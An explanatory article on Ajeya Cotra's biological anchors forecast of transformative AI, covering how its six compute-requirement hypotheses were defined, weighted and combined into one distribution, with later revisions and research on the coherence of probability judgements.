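# Setting and combining probabilities over mutually exclusive hypotheses about the compute needed for transformative AI

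## What is being forecast, and which hypotheses compete?

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence with an effect on the world at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Some researchers forecast when it will arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then the year in which a developer could pay for that much. Estimates of the amount differ enormously, so these forecasters consider several rival hypotheses about it, give each a weight, and combine them into one probability for each year.

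The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report she wrote as an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She tied each of her six hypotheses to a biological quantity, such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. The report's median date for TAI was 2050, but Cotra had moved it to 2040 by August 2022, according to Hadshar's comparison of Cotra's inputs with those of a forecasting tournament. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. He attributed the error mainly to Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress, not to the six hypotheses.

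### The quantity in question

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Forecasters measure the total computation of a training run in FLOP, and the speed of a machine or a brain in FLOP per second. In the notation used here, 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 1e18 is three OOM above 1e15. Training AlphaStar, a system that plays StarCraft, took about 1e23 FLOP, the most of any training run in 2019. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about ten models above 1e26 FLOP by 2026.

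Cotra wanted to know in which year an AI project could afford the computation to train a "transformative model", meaning a single trained model that would bring about TAI if people ran many copies of it. In an interview with Filan in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she set the threshold at economic growth ten times faster than today's, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. The single model is a proxy, since TAI could come earlier if a collection of specialised systems brought it about together, or later if developers had the computation but lacked the data and training environments.

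The question then becomes how much computation the training would take and when somebody will be able to buy it. The rival hypotheses are about the amount, specifically the *2020 compute requirement*, which is the least computation that would train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Fixing the algorithms at one date lets Cotra treat later improvements separately, as a discount that grows with time. It also means that readers can't compare a 2026 training run directly with her figures, because better algorithms get more out of each FLOP. Most of the uncertainty in the forecast comes from this quantity. Cotra told Filan that her estimates of it span about 22 OOM.

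### The brain as a yardstick

Forecasters were using estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when AI would arrive long before 2020. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, traces the approach to Good in 1966 and Moravec in 1998. In the version Cotra described to Filan, which she associated with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, the forecaster estimates the computing power of the brain, extrapolates the falling price of hardware, and expects human-level AI once a computer that powerful costs a thousand or ten thousand dollars. Such forecasts tended to give dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they left out the compute needed to find the right program, without which a computer as powerful as a brain is of little use. Training is the search for that program, and each of her hypotheses is a guess at how much compute the search will take.

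All six hypotheses depend on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, which Cotra puts at about 1e15 FLOP per second. She took it from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's investigation for Open Philanthropy. The central argument is that the brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. Sceptics reply that a neuron may do a great deal of computing internally. But there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so this internal computing would dominate the total only if it took more than a thousand times as many FLOP per neuron as a synapse uses. Cotra called the brain estimate the most important parameter in the model. An error in it would shift all six hypotheses together, and reweighting them would not correct it.

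### Six answers

The **lifetime anchor** is the cheapest. On this hypothesis, training a transformative model takes computation comparable to what a child's brain performs while growing up. A person needs about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity, which gives

1e15 FLOP per second × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP.

Cotra then raised the estimate by about 3 OOM, to 1e27, though she called the size of the shift somewhat arbitrary. Her reasons were that AI systems learn from far more experience than people do (AlphaStar played the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes) and that human-made artefacts tend to cost much more to produce than their natural counterparts. Correcting for amounts of compute so small that some company would probably have succeeded with them already raises the median to about 1e28.

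Three **neural network hypotheses** take a different route. Here Cotra assumed a model of roughly the brain's size and extrapolated from existing systems what it would cost to train one. Her formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α.

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it needs to take in as much as a person does in one second. She set F at about 1e16, one OOM above the brain, because engineers in 2020 were worse designers than evolution, even though the model could need fewer abilities than a human has. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and is about 3e14. K·P^α is the number of data points the model needs. The exponent α is about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data.

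The remaining term, H, is the *effective horizon length*, which is how much experience a model must process to learn whether a change to it helped or hurt. That much experience counts as one data point. For a language model predicting the next word, a data point ends almost at once. In the interview with Filan, Cotra also mentioned a ten-minute game of StarCraft that is won or lost, an hour spent on a hard mathematics problem before checking the answer, and an animal's whole life up to the point where it has reproduced or failed to. Since H multiplies everything else, going from seconds to years adds seven or eight OOM to the compute needed. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and divided its range into three.

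- **Short horizon**, 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds. Quick feedback, of the kind a model gets from predicting what comes next, teaches it nearly everything it needs, and longer skills follow at little extra cost. The median requirement is about 1e31 FLOP.
- **Medium horizon**, 1,000 to 1 million subjective seconds, or 17 minutes to 12 days. The model has to learn from longer stretches of work, but researchers find ways to avoid waiting years for each result. The median is about 3e34.
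- **Long horizon**, 1 million to 1 billion subjective seconds, or 12 days to 32 years. A transformative model must pick up new skills as efficiently as a person, and natural selection tuned that ability over generations that lasted months or years, so a training run may have to wait about as long to see which of two models learns better. The median is about 1e38.

The choice among these three hypotheses depends largely on whether long tasks break down into short ones. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), a summary for lay readers, gives the example of writing an essay. A model that gets a million tries at writing a good next sentence might then be able to write whole essays without needing a million tries at those.

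The **genome anchor** keeps the brain-like F and a long horizon of one to 32 years, but assumes a smaller model. The human genome holds only about 7.5e8 bytes, yet it is enough to direct the growth of a brain that learns. On this hypothesis, a transformative model needs about as many parameters as the genome has bytes. It therefore needs far fewer data points, which brings the median down to about 3e33 FLOP. Cotra told Filan that this anchor lies halfway between the lifetime and evolution anchors, because researchers would have to find something like a baby's learning algorithm but could search for it much more efficiently than evolution did.

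The **evolution anchor** has no such shortcut. Training takes about as much computation as all nervous systems performed from the first neurons to modern humans. Cotra estimated that our ancestors at a typical moment numbered about 1e21 and had the brainpower of a nematode worm, about 1e4 FLOP per second each. Together they performed 1e25 FLOP per second, and about 1e16 seconds have gone by since neurons appeared:

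1e25 FLOP per second × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP.

She left the median there. Human designers could surely improve on natural selection in some respects, but she had also left out some of the compute required, and she assumed the two roughly cancelled out.

Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report lists slightly different medians for three of these hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Median in Cotra's text (FLOP) | Median in Epoch AI's summary (FLOP) |
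|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 1e27, or 1e28 after correction | 1e28 |
| Short-horizon neural network | 1e31 | 1e32 |
| Genome anchor | 3e33 | 1e33 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3e34 | 3e34 |
| Long-horizon neural network | 1e38 | 1e37 |
| Evolution anchor | 1e41 | 1e41 |

The difference for the three neural network hypotheses looks like rounding. Their typical horizons are 3 OOM apart, so their medians should be too. With the middle median at 3e34, the other two should be 3e31 and 3e37, and each published pair is half an OOM from those values. This difference matters little compared with the spread within each hypothesis, which extends several OOM on either side of its median.

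### Making the hypotheses exclusive

Hypotheses are *mutually exclusive* if no two can be true together, and *exhaustive* if at least one must be true. When a list is both, exactly one hypothesis is true and the probabilities add up to one.

The six hypotheses are not mutually exclusive if they are read as training methods, because more than one method could work. Short-horizon training might work at 1e31 FLOP, and long-horizon training might also work at 1e38 FLOP. Someone could consistently give the short-horizon method a 60 per cent chance of working and the long-horizon method an 80 per cent chance, but those probabilities add up to 140 per cent, so they cannot be shares of one total.

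Cotra avoided this by attaching each probability to the *minimum* computation that would suffice. If both methods work, the minimum is the 1e31 that the short-horizon method needs, so the short-horizon hypothesis is the true one. If the person in the example assumes that the long-horizon method works whenever the short-horizon one does, they should give 60 per cent to the short-horizon hypothesis and only the remaining 20 per cent to the long-horizon one.

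Cotra also construed the hypotheses broadly. If researchers trained a transformative model by a method she had never thought of, and the computation fell squarely in the range a hypothesis predicts, that hypothesis would count as correct. Each hypothesis is therefore a claim about the amount of computation needed, and the biological story attached to it is a reason to expect that amount. The ranges overlap, however. A requirement of 1e33 FLOP would fit the genome anchor well, but it would also be plausible under the short- or medium-horizon hypothesis, so even an exact measurement might not reveal which was right. The hypotheses are exclusive because Cotra stipulates that one distribution is the right description of the minimum computation needed. This stipulation is enough for the arithmetic, but it makes it harder to say exactly what a weight on a hypothesis is a bet on.

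The six hypotheses are also not exhaustive. The true requirement could be larger than even the evolution anchor predicts, so Cotra added a seventh possibility, "none of the above", to cover that case. She added no similar option at the low end, where she treated any amount below AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP as ruled out.

### From several hypotheses to one distribution

With an exclusive and exhaustive list in hand, the *law of total probability* does the combining. For any event A and hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ,

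P(A) = P(H₁)·P(A | H₁) + P(H₂)·P(A | H₂) + … + P(Hₙ)·P(A | Hₙ).

P(A | H₁) is the probability of A given that H₁ is true. The law holds because exactly one of the hypotheses is true whenever A happens, so the terms on the right cover every way A can happen and count each once.

Take a case with two hypotheses, Cheap with a probability of 0.25 and Dear with 0.75. Let A be the event that 1e30 FLOP is enough. Suppose A has a probability of 0.8 if Cheap is true and 0.2 if Dear is true. Then

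P(A) = 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35.

Repeating the sum for other amounts of computation gives each amount a *cumulative probability*, the probability that the requirement is at or below that amount.

| Amount of computation | Enough if Cheap is true | Enough if Dear is true | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e25 FLOP | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1e30 FLOP | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 1e35 FLOP | 1 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
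| 1e40 FLOP | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column describes a *mixture distribution*, the weighted sum of the hypotheses' separate distributions. Its median, where the combined probability passes 0.5, lies between 1e30 and 1e35.

A mixture averages probabilities, not amounts of computation. With equal weights on the lifetime anchor at 1e28 and the evolution anchor at 1e41, the mixture leaves half the probability around each amount, so a forecaster who uses it still sees a real chance that a comparatively small training run would be enough. Averaging the two amounts instead gives 5e40, which depends almost entirely on the evolution anchor. Averaging their exponents gives about 3e34, a compromise that a believer in either hypothesis would reject.

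Cotra's overall distribution for the 2020 compute requirement is a mixture of seven components, one for each of the six anchor hypotheses and one for the case where none of them holds. She could not estimate how far beyond the evolution anchor the requirement would then lie, so she drew an arbitrary placeholder on her chart, whose position does not affect the forecast. The weight on this seventh component lowers the probability that TAI arrives this century, because she assumed that it will not if all six hypotheses are false.

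## How were the weights on the hypotheses chosen?

Cotra set the weights on the mixture's seven components by judgement, as she had no experiment to take them from. She told Filan that this was the "most subjective and fraught part" of the exercise, and that almost all the criticism she had received was about the weights rather than where she centred a particular hypothesis or how widely she spread it. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), her post releasing the report, she warned that her figures were still "very much in flux".

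She ordered the hypotheses by how much compute they required. Starting with the one that required the most, she estimated how likely it was that this hypothesis or one requiring less compute would work. She divided the probability among the individual hypotheses only after making that estimate.

### Starting from the expensive end

Cotra first judged that the amount of compute estimated by the evolution anchor, or less, had a 90 per cent chance of being enough for transformative AI. That left 10 per cent for the possibility that none of the hypotheses was right, though she thought 25 per cent would also be defensible.

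Her second judgement was that the long-horizon hypothesis or something cheaper had an 80 per cent probability of working. She called the long-horizon hypothesis a "naive default" that errs on the conservative side. It takes the roughly brain-sized model that all three neural network hypotheses share and adds four assumptions:

- The network looks like existing ones, with about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per subjective second.
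- The model has to be good at *meta-learning*, which means that its training must teach it to pick up new skills by itself, and each data point for this lasts subjective months or years.
- The data requirement grows with the number of parameters as it does for existing models.
- No shortcut can replace the long stretches of experience.

Cotra saw two ways in which even this much computation could fall short. First, *stochastic gradient descent*, the method developers use to train networks by adjusting the parameters in many small steps, might keep getting stuck on mediocre models even when some setting of the parameters would produce a transformative one. Second, her numbers might be too small, because the model had to be far larger than a brain or needed far more data per parameter. She thought both were possible but saw no strong reason to be confident in either, given how many useful behaviours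 the method had already produced.

An obvious objection to the long-horizon hypothesis in 2020 was that no model could learn an unfamiliar skill as quickly as a person does. Cotra answered it with a cost estimate. Suppose the skill is playing a new video game, with one subjective hour per data point, and the model has to be somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and 3e9 parameters. Her formula then gives about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at the prices she assumed for 2020. Nobody had much reason to spend that much on a model that was good at new video games, so it was not surprising that none existed. This answers the objection, but it gives no positive evidence for the hypothesis.

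She could see how someone might say one third where she said 80 per cent, but not how they could go much lower.

### Dividing up the 80 per cent

Anyone who thinks less computation would be enough has to reject at least one of the default assumptions. Cotra directly judged each of the four hypotheses that require less computation.

She gave the **lifetime anchor** 5 per cent. It could be true in two ways. First, a model much smaller than the brain might be enough, and might learn from data points only one to ten seconds long. That would make engineers far better designers than evolution, which she doubted. Second, researchers might build a large model that learns some transformative task about as efficiently as a baby could, but they would have to do so within two to five years, the time her definition of the 2020 requirement allows. All the evidence was that existing systems need many more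 examples than people do. She also marked the hypothesis down because it implied that several companies could already have afforded to build a transformative model, and none had built one.

Some people had told Cotra that a model with the right curriculum would master the basics quickly and then learn more efficiently by its own methods. She told Filan that she did not believe this but put some weight on their judgement. Filan asked whether developmental psychology could help, since the lifetime anchor resembles the view that a child's mind starts as a blank slate. Cotra had avoided that literature because she expected it to be a mess. She also doubted that it would settle much, because a baby could be born knowing almost nothing and still have a very efficient way of learning that took evolution a long time to find.

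The **short-horizon** hypothesis got a weight of 20 per cent. A forecaster who accepts it believes either that there are shortcuts for training a model to plan far ahead or that a transformative model doesn't need to. Cotra described several possible shortcuts. People can reward a model immediately for behaviour that they know will bring benefits much later, as parents do with homework and tooth-brushing. A model could learn, one at a time, the short steps of reasoning that make up a long decision. Some skills also carry over from short problems to long ones, so a model that has worked out the rules of arithmetic can add numbers longer than any in its training data. Several researchers had also told her it was plausible that most of the training compute would go to learning to predict what comes next.

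The **medium-horizon** hypothesis got the most weight, 30 per cent. It relies on the same shortcuts, but they don't have to work as well. If meta-learning would naturally have a horizon of several subjective months, the shortcuts have to shorten it by 2 or 3 OOM to reach the medium range and by 5 or 6 to reach the short one. Cotra also felt that a model trained over hours or days should be able to do substantially more important work than one trained over seconds or minutes. People already do some valuable work in episodes of about that length, such as when an investor looks into a new company or a doctor takes on a new case.

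One of Cotra's side calculations illustrates how uncertain this division is. Suppose a model has to learn skills on timescales from one second to a billion seconds, in tenfold steps. A fraction *q* of the training data goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next, and so on. The effective horizon length is then the average timescale over all the data. It is 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8, which is in the short range, between three and four days if *q* is 0.6, which is in the medium range, and 4.4 years if *q* is 0.2, which is well into the long range. Nobody had measured anything like *q*. Cotra started the project inclined to think that long-horizon experience would account for most of the training compute, and was very unsure by the end.

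The **genome anchor** got 10 per cent. It requires rejecting the assumption that the amount of long-horizon data depends on the number of parameters in an ordinary network. Cotra distinguished two versions. In the first, researchers design a network with about a million times fewer parameters than usual for its computing power. She was quite sceptical of this, because such a network would be much cheaper to train, so researchers would already be using one if it were easy to make. In the second, the network is ordinary, and the size of the genome only indicates how much of its training has to be long-horizon. She found this more plausible, but the video game counted against both versions. If the model needed only one hour-long data point for each of 7.5e8 parameters, training it would cost less than $3 million. Researchers could easily have paid that, but their attempts at meta-learning had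 produced no such model.

These four weights add up to 65 per cent. Cotra then obtained the last two by subtraction, giving the long-horizon hypothesis the 15 per cent needed to bring the total to 80 and the evolution anchor the 10 per cent needed to bring it to 90.

| Hypothesis, cheapest first | Weight | Running total | How Cotra arrived at the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 5% | Judged directly |
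| Short horizon | 20% | 25% | Judged directly |
| Genome anchor | 10% | 35% | Judged directly |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 65% | Judged directly |
| Long horizon | 15% | 80% | 80 − 65 |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | 90% | 90 − 80 |
| None of the above | 10% | 100% | 100 − 90 |

The long-horizon hypothesis has only half the weight of the medium-horizon hypothesis, even though it is called the "default". It is the default only in the sense that a forecaster ends up there if every shortcut fails, and Cotra thought it more likely than not that something would reduce the compute needed. In discussion of the draft, she added that the long-horizon and evolution hypotheses seemed to her less consistent with the evidence as a whole than the short- and medium-horizon ones.

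Epoch AI gives different figures in its summary, with 15 per cent for the short horizon, 30 for the medium and 20 for the long. It probably swapped the first and last by mistake, since the figures are 20, 30 and 15 in the text of Cotra's report, in a filled-in copy of her spreadsheet and in *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander's review of the report. The swap leaves the total for the three at 65 per cent, but it takes 5 percentage points from the probability that a short-horizon amount of computation is enough, which makes the forecast slightly later.

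### What judging cumulatively gains

One advantage is that the question is easier to understand. A researcher can answer "Would 1e38 FLOP be enough?" by thinking about what could go wrong with a single training run that large. To answer "Is the long-horizon hypothesis the right one?", they have to judge both that the long-horizon amount is enough and that no smaller amount is. Because the ranges overlap, they must also decide which hypothesis an amount belongs to when it fits two of them.

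Cumulative probabilities are also easy to check. They can't exceed 100 per cent, and they can't fall as the amount of computation rises, since whatever works with a smaller budget also works with a larger one. Someone who judges six hypotheses one by one can easily assign weights that add up to more than 100 per cent, and then has to decide which ones to reduce. Cotra avoided this by settling the total before dividing it among the hypotheses.

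A weight set by subtraction can be far off even when the numbers it comes from are only slightly wrong. Cotra argued for the 80 per cent and for the weights on the four hypotheses that need less compute, which total 65 per cent, but gave no separate argument in the report that 15 per cent was right for the long-horizon hypothesis. If the 80 should be 85 and the 65 should be 60, the long-horizon weight should be 25 per cent. If the errors go the other way, it should be 5 per cent.

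The figures that Cotra called defensible have much larger effects. Suppose someone puts a total of one third on the long-horizon hypothesis and the four that need less compute. Those four can't keep their combined 65 per cent, which exceeds the new total. Shrinking all five weights in proportion gives about 2 per cent to the lifetime anchor, 8 to the short horizon, 4 to the genome anchor, 13 to the medium horizon and 6 to the long. If the cumulative probability at the evolution anchor stays at 90 per cent, that anchor gets 57 per cent, nearly six times what Cotra gave it. Even the milder change from 90 to 75 per cent at the evolution anchor means lowering the second judgement too, because 75 is less than 80.

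Cotra used the cumulative method only for the top two steps. She judged the four hypotheses requiring the least computation one at a time, mentioning in passing that the first three totalled 35 per cent. To apply the cumulative method to these as well, a reader can ask whether a medium-horizon amount of computation has a 65 per cent chance of being enough, and adjust the weights if that seems wrong.

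### Do other weights give a different answer?

Cotra told Filan that she first gave all the hypotheses equal weight and looked at the forecast. The median date and the probability of TAI within 30 years were both close to her final ones. She would have been nervous if they had been very different. Splitting the weight equally among only the three neural network hypotheses also gave a similar forecast.

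This is unsurprising. If the 10 per cent for none of the above stays fixed, equal weights are 15 per cent each, and the running totals are 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. Cotra's are 5, 25, 35, 65, 80 and 90. The two sets are only 5 points apart at the medium horizon, where both pass one half. They differ most in proportion at the low-compute end, where equal weighting triples the weight on the lifetime anchor. When Filan pressed her, Cotra agreed that the probabilities for the next five and ten years came out quite different. Open Philanthropy cared most about those years, so the check is much less reassuring about the part of the forecast that would have changed its decisions than about the median.

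Alexander also tried his own weights in *Biological Anchors*, giving the genome anchor no weight and each of the other five 20 per cent, because he liked the lifetime anchor more than Cotra did and the genome anchor less. He also lowered the ceiling on spending and the rate of economic growth, assumed faster progress in algorithms, and had hardware prices fall more slowly. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, which he considered a small change. Since he changed the weights and the other assumptions together, and some of the changes pull in opposite directions, the result doesn't measure the effect of the weights alone.

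Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who has worked with Epoch AI, published a more systematic revision in 2022. It has three sets of weights: a best guess, an aggressive version, and a personal view that Hobbhahn called an "independent impression". Each set adds up to 90 per cent, as Cotra's does. The table gives each weight with the running total in brackets.

| Hypothesis | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive | Hobbhahn, personal |
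|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5 (5) | 10 (10) | 16 (16) | 10 (10) |
| Short horizon | 20 (25) | 24 (34) | 40 (56) | 30 (40) |
| Genome anchor | 10 (35) | 1 (35) | 1 (57) | 1 (41) |
| Medium horizon | 30 (65) | 35 (70) | 20 (77) | 31 (72) |
| Long horizon | 15 (80) | 17 (87) | 10 (87) | 13 (85) |
| Evolution anchor | 10 (90) | 3 (90) | 3 (90) | 5 (90) |
| Median year | about 2052 | about 2036 | about 2032 | about 2041 |

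Hobbhahn cut the weight on the genome anchor to 1 per cent because it seemed implausible to treat bytes in a genome like parameters in a network. He lowered the weight on the evolution anchor because gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary search, and developers can skip large parts of what evolution did by building human knowledge into a system.

Some of these weights individually look very different from Cotra's, but the running totals for the best guess are never more than 9 percentage points from hers, and they are identical at the genome anchor. The median date is still 16 years earlier, and Hobbhahn attributed most of that shift to two other inputs. One was the computing power that a transformative model needs, which Cotra set at ten times the brain's and Hobbhahn at about a third of it. The other was algorithmic progress, where Hobbhahn assumed that the computation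 required halves every 1.3 to 1.6 years and Cotra assumed every 2 to 3.5. In the aggressive version, the weights differ substantially from Cotra's, with 56 per cent on the two hypotheses that require the least compute, against her 25.

The personal weights are harder to interpret. Hobbhahn wanted that forecast to allow for wars, pandemics, economic crises and unknown unknowns, which the model leaves out, and adjusted the weights until the final distribution of dates looked right. Hobbhahn advised readers to ignore the individual weights in that column and look only at the dates. Weights adjusted in this way are no longer probabilities that a certain amount of computation is needed. Cotra's 15 per cent on the long horizon can therefore be compared with the 17 per cent in Hobbhahn's best guess, but not with the 13 per cent in the personal weights.

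## How do raw weights become probabilities, and does the list of hypotheses change them?

Cotra's spreadsheet lets readers enter their own weights and see the resulting forecast. The weights don't have to add up to one, because the spreadsheet rescales them.

### The arithmetic

The user enters the none-of-the-above probability, *q*, and gives each hypothesis a weight "conditional on at least one being true". For this they set aside the possibility that the whole list is wrong and compare the six hypotheses only with each other. The spreadsheet then displays a probability for each hypothesis and a running total. Its results fit the formula

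pᵢ = (1 − q) × wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₆),

where wᵢ is the raw weight on a hypothesis and pᵢ is its probability. Dividing by the sum is the normalisation, and it gives probabilities conditional on at least one hypothesis being true. Multiplying by 1 − *q*, the probability that at least one is true, removes the condition.

The blank template has a weight of 1 on every hypothesis and *q* at zero. The filled-in copy has Cotra's weights and *q* at 10 per cent.

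| | Lifetime | Short | Genome | Medium | Long | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank: weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blank: probability | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Blank: running total | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 100% |
| Filled in: weight | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Filled in: probability | 5% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Filled in: running total | 5% | 25% | 35% | 65% | 80% | 90% |

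For the medium horizon in the filled-in copy, the formula gives 0.90 × 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.30.

The weights in the filled-in copy add up to 0.90, so they are not strictly conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of the medium-horizon hypothesis is 0.30 / 0.90, or 33 per cent. The forecast depends only on the ratios between the weights, so entering 1, 4, 2, 6, 3 and 2 would produce the same result.

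Users can go wrong when they change a single weight. Suppose someone wants to give the lifetime anchor 15 per cent and changes its weight from 0.05 to 0.15. The weights now add up to 1.00, so the lifetime anchor gets 13.5 per cent, and the medium horizon falls from 30 to 27 per cent although its weight hasn't changed. To get 15 per cent, the user would have to enter 0.17.

Raising *q* lowers the probability of every hypothesis by the same proportion. If *q* goes from 10 to 25 per cent, the total probability of the six hypotheses falls from 90 to 75 per cent, so each one's probability is multiplied by 0.75/0.90, or five sixths.

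| Hypothesis | Probability, q = 10% | Probability, q = 25% | Running total, q = 10% | Running total, q = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 4.2% | 5% | 4.2% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 16.7% | 25% | 20.8% |
| Genome anchor | 10% | 8.3% | 35% | 29.2% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 25.0% | 65% | 54.2% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 12.5% | 80% | 66.7% |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | 8.3% | 90% | 75.0% |

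The ratios are unchanged, so the medium horizon is still one and a half times as probable as the short horizon. That is correct if the reason for the extra doubt applies equally to all six hypotheses. But someone might raise *q* because they now think that any method needing long stretches of experience would require far more compute than Cotra estimated. They should then take the 15 points from the long-horizon and evolution hypotheses, which would make the running total at the medium horizon 65 per cent instead of 54. The spreadsheet applies the same scaling in both cases, so this user has to enter new weights as well as a new *q*.

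### Does rescaling make judgements more accurate?

Normalisation works on any list of non-negative numbers that aren't all zero. A user who thinks the lifetime anchor is a hundred times as likely as the evolution anchor gets a consistent set of probabilities, and so does a user who thinks the reverse. The same division appears in Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. *Bayes' Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that one multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by how well that hypothesis predicted the evidence, then divides by the total for all the hypotheses. Dividing by the total doesn't change the ratios between the numbers, so if those ratios are wrong, the ratios between the probabilities will be wrong too.

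People's raw judgements need some correction, because the probabilities they give to mutually exclusive hypotheses often add up to more than 100 per cent. The psychologists Tversky and Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that this happens because people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. "An accident" and "a traffic accident, a drowning, an electrocution or any other accident" cover the same deaths, but the longer description brings more possibilities to mind and so seems more probable. On this theory, the probabilities people give to two complementary hypotheses add up to 100 per cent, but those they give to three or more add up to more than that.

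A more recent theory gives a formula for the excess. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023), a person judges a hypothesis by drawing N examples from memory or imagination and counting how many fit. They then shade the answer towards one half, as though they had seen α extra examples on each side. If the underlying probability is P, the average judgement is

(N × P + α) / (N + 2α),

and the judgements on M exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses add up to

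1 + (M − 2) × α / (N + 2α).

The total is 100 per cent for two hypotheses and rises with each one added. With ten examples and α equal to 1, the total for six hypotheses is 133 per cent.

If people do judge this way, normalising corrects the total but leaves a bias. For example, hypotheses with underlying probabilities of 5 and 40 per cent receive raw judgements of 12.5 and 41.7 per cent. Dividing by the total of 1.33 gives 9.4 and 31.3 per cent, which brings the unlikely hypothesis closer to its underlying probability but moves the likely one much further away. Compared with their underlying probabilities, all six hypotheses have moved towards an equal share of one sixth.

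Two experiments tested rescaling on real judgements, with different results. In the earlier one, 50 British intelligence analysts judged the probability that a man from a fictional region belonged to each of its four tribes. They learned each tribe's size, how common twelve characteristics were in it, such as speaking a certain language, and which of these characteristics the man had. Half of the analysts used the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, a technique that intelligence agencies teach, in which the analyst draws up a grid of hypotheses and evidence and marks where they conflict. The four probabilities added up to 177 per cent on average in that group and 154 per cent in the other, though the difference could be due to chance.

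The analysts' raw judgements differed from the answers the researchers had calculated using Bayes' theorem by 23 percentage points on average. Dividing each analyst's judgements by their sum cut the error to 13 points. Much of that gain had nothing to do with what the analysts knew, since a similar correction cut the error of randomly generated answers from 33 points to 21. The analysts also ranked the tribes' probabilities poorly. The correlation between their ranking and the correct one averaged below 0.3, where 1 would be perfect, and rescaling can't improve a ranking.

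Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used vaguer evidence of the kind analysts usually get. They gave 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check, with a finding such as "likely", and two informants with reliability ratings. Participants had already stated the probability they attached to each of these terms, so the researchers could calculate what each person should have concluded from their own numbers.

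The two probabilities added up to between 113 and 121 per cent, depending on the total strength of the evidence. This contradicts the prediction that people's probabilities for just two hypotheses add up to 100 per cent. Rescaling did not improve the judgements, since their average distance from a participant's own Bayesian answer was 31 points before and 33 after.

One of the cases shows why. Participants on average gave the gang member hypothesis 67 per cent and the street artist hypothesis 51, when their own reading of the evidence implied 71 and 29. Rescaling gave 58 and 42, which brought the street artist figure closer to the implied value but moved the gang member figure, which had been nearly right, 9 points further away. The participants' main mistake was staying too close to an even split. Even after rescaling, their answers were on average only 13 points from it, while the Bayesian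 answers were 33 points away.

Rescaling therefore helps when most of the error comes from an inflated total, as it did for the analysts judging four tribes, but does little when the error is in the ratios between hypotheses. Cotra's weights and her *q* already added up to 100 per cent, so rescaling could not change them, and any mistake in them is in the ratios. Both experiments also had a calculated answer to compare the judgements with, but nobody has one for the compute requirement.

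### Splitting and merging hypotheses

Cotra's three neural network hypotheses differ only in their effective horizon length, which ranges over nine orders of magnitude. She could equally well have covered the same possibilities with one hypothesis or with nine.

With equal weights, this choice determines how much probability the family receives. The table assumes that *q* is zero.

| Neural network hypotheses on the list | Length of list | Share of the neural network family | Share of each other hypothesis |
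|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 6 | 50% | 17% |
| 9 | 12 | 75% | 8% |

The probabilities change from one row to the next even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. Probabilities that depend on how someone divides up the possibilities are called *partition dependent*.

This weakens the check in which Cotra gave all six hypotheses equal weight and found a median close to her own. If she had instead counted the neural network family as one hypothesis out of four and split its share equally among the three horizons, the running totals with *q* at 10 per cent would have been 22.5, 30, 52.5, 60, 67.5 and 90 per cent. They would have passed one half at the genome anchor instead of the medium horizon, a difference of only one OOM. The middle of the distribution is therefore fairly stable, but the lifetime anchor would have had 22.5 per cent instead of the 15 per cent it gets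 when all six hypotheses have equal weight, and more than four times the 5 per cent Cotra gave it.

The number of hypotheses on a list can also affect how people interpret their weights. *Model and R code description for SCTLD Etiology Elicitation* describes a survey in which 15 experts judged ten hypotheses about the cause of stony coral tissue loss disease. The method normalises each expert's points, estimates an average weight for each hypothesis, and subtracts an equal share, which is one divided by the number of hypotheses. It treats a positive result as evidence for the hypothesis and a negative one as evidence against it. With ten hypotheses, an equal share is 10 per cent, so a weight of 12 per cent counts as evidence for a hypothesis. If the researchers merged some of its rivals to make a list of eight, an equal share would be 12.5 per cent, and the same weight would count as evidence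 against it.

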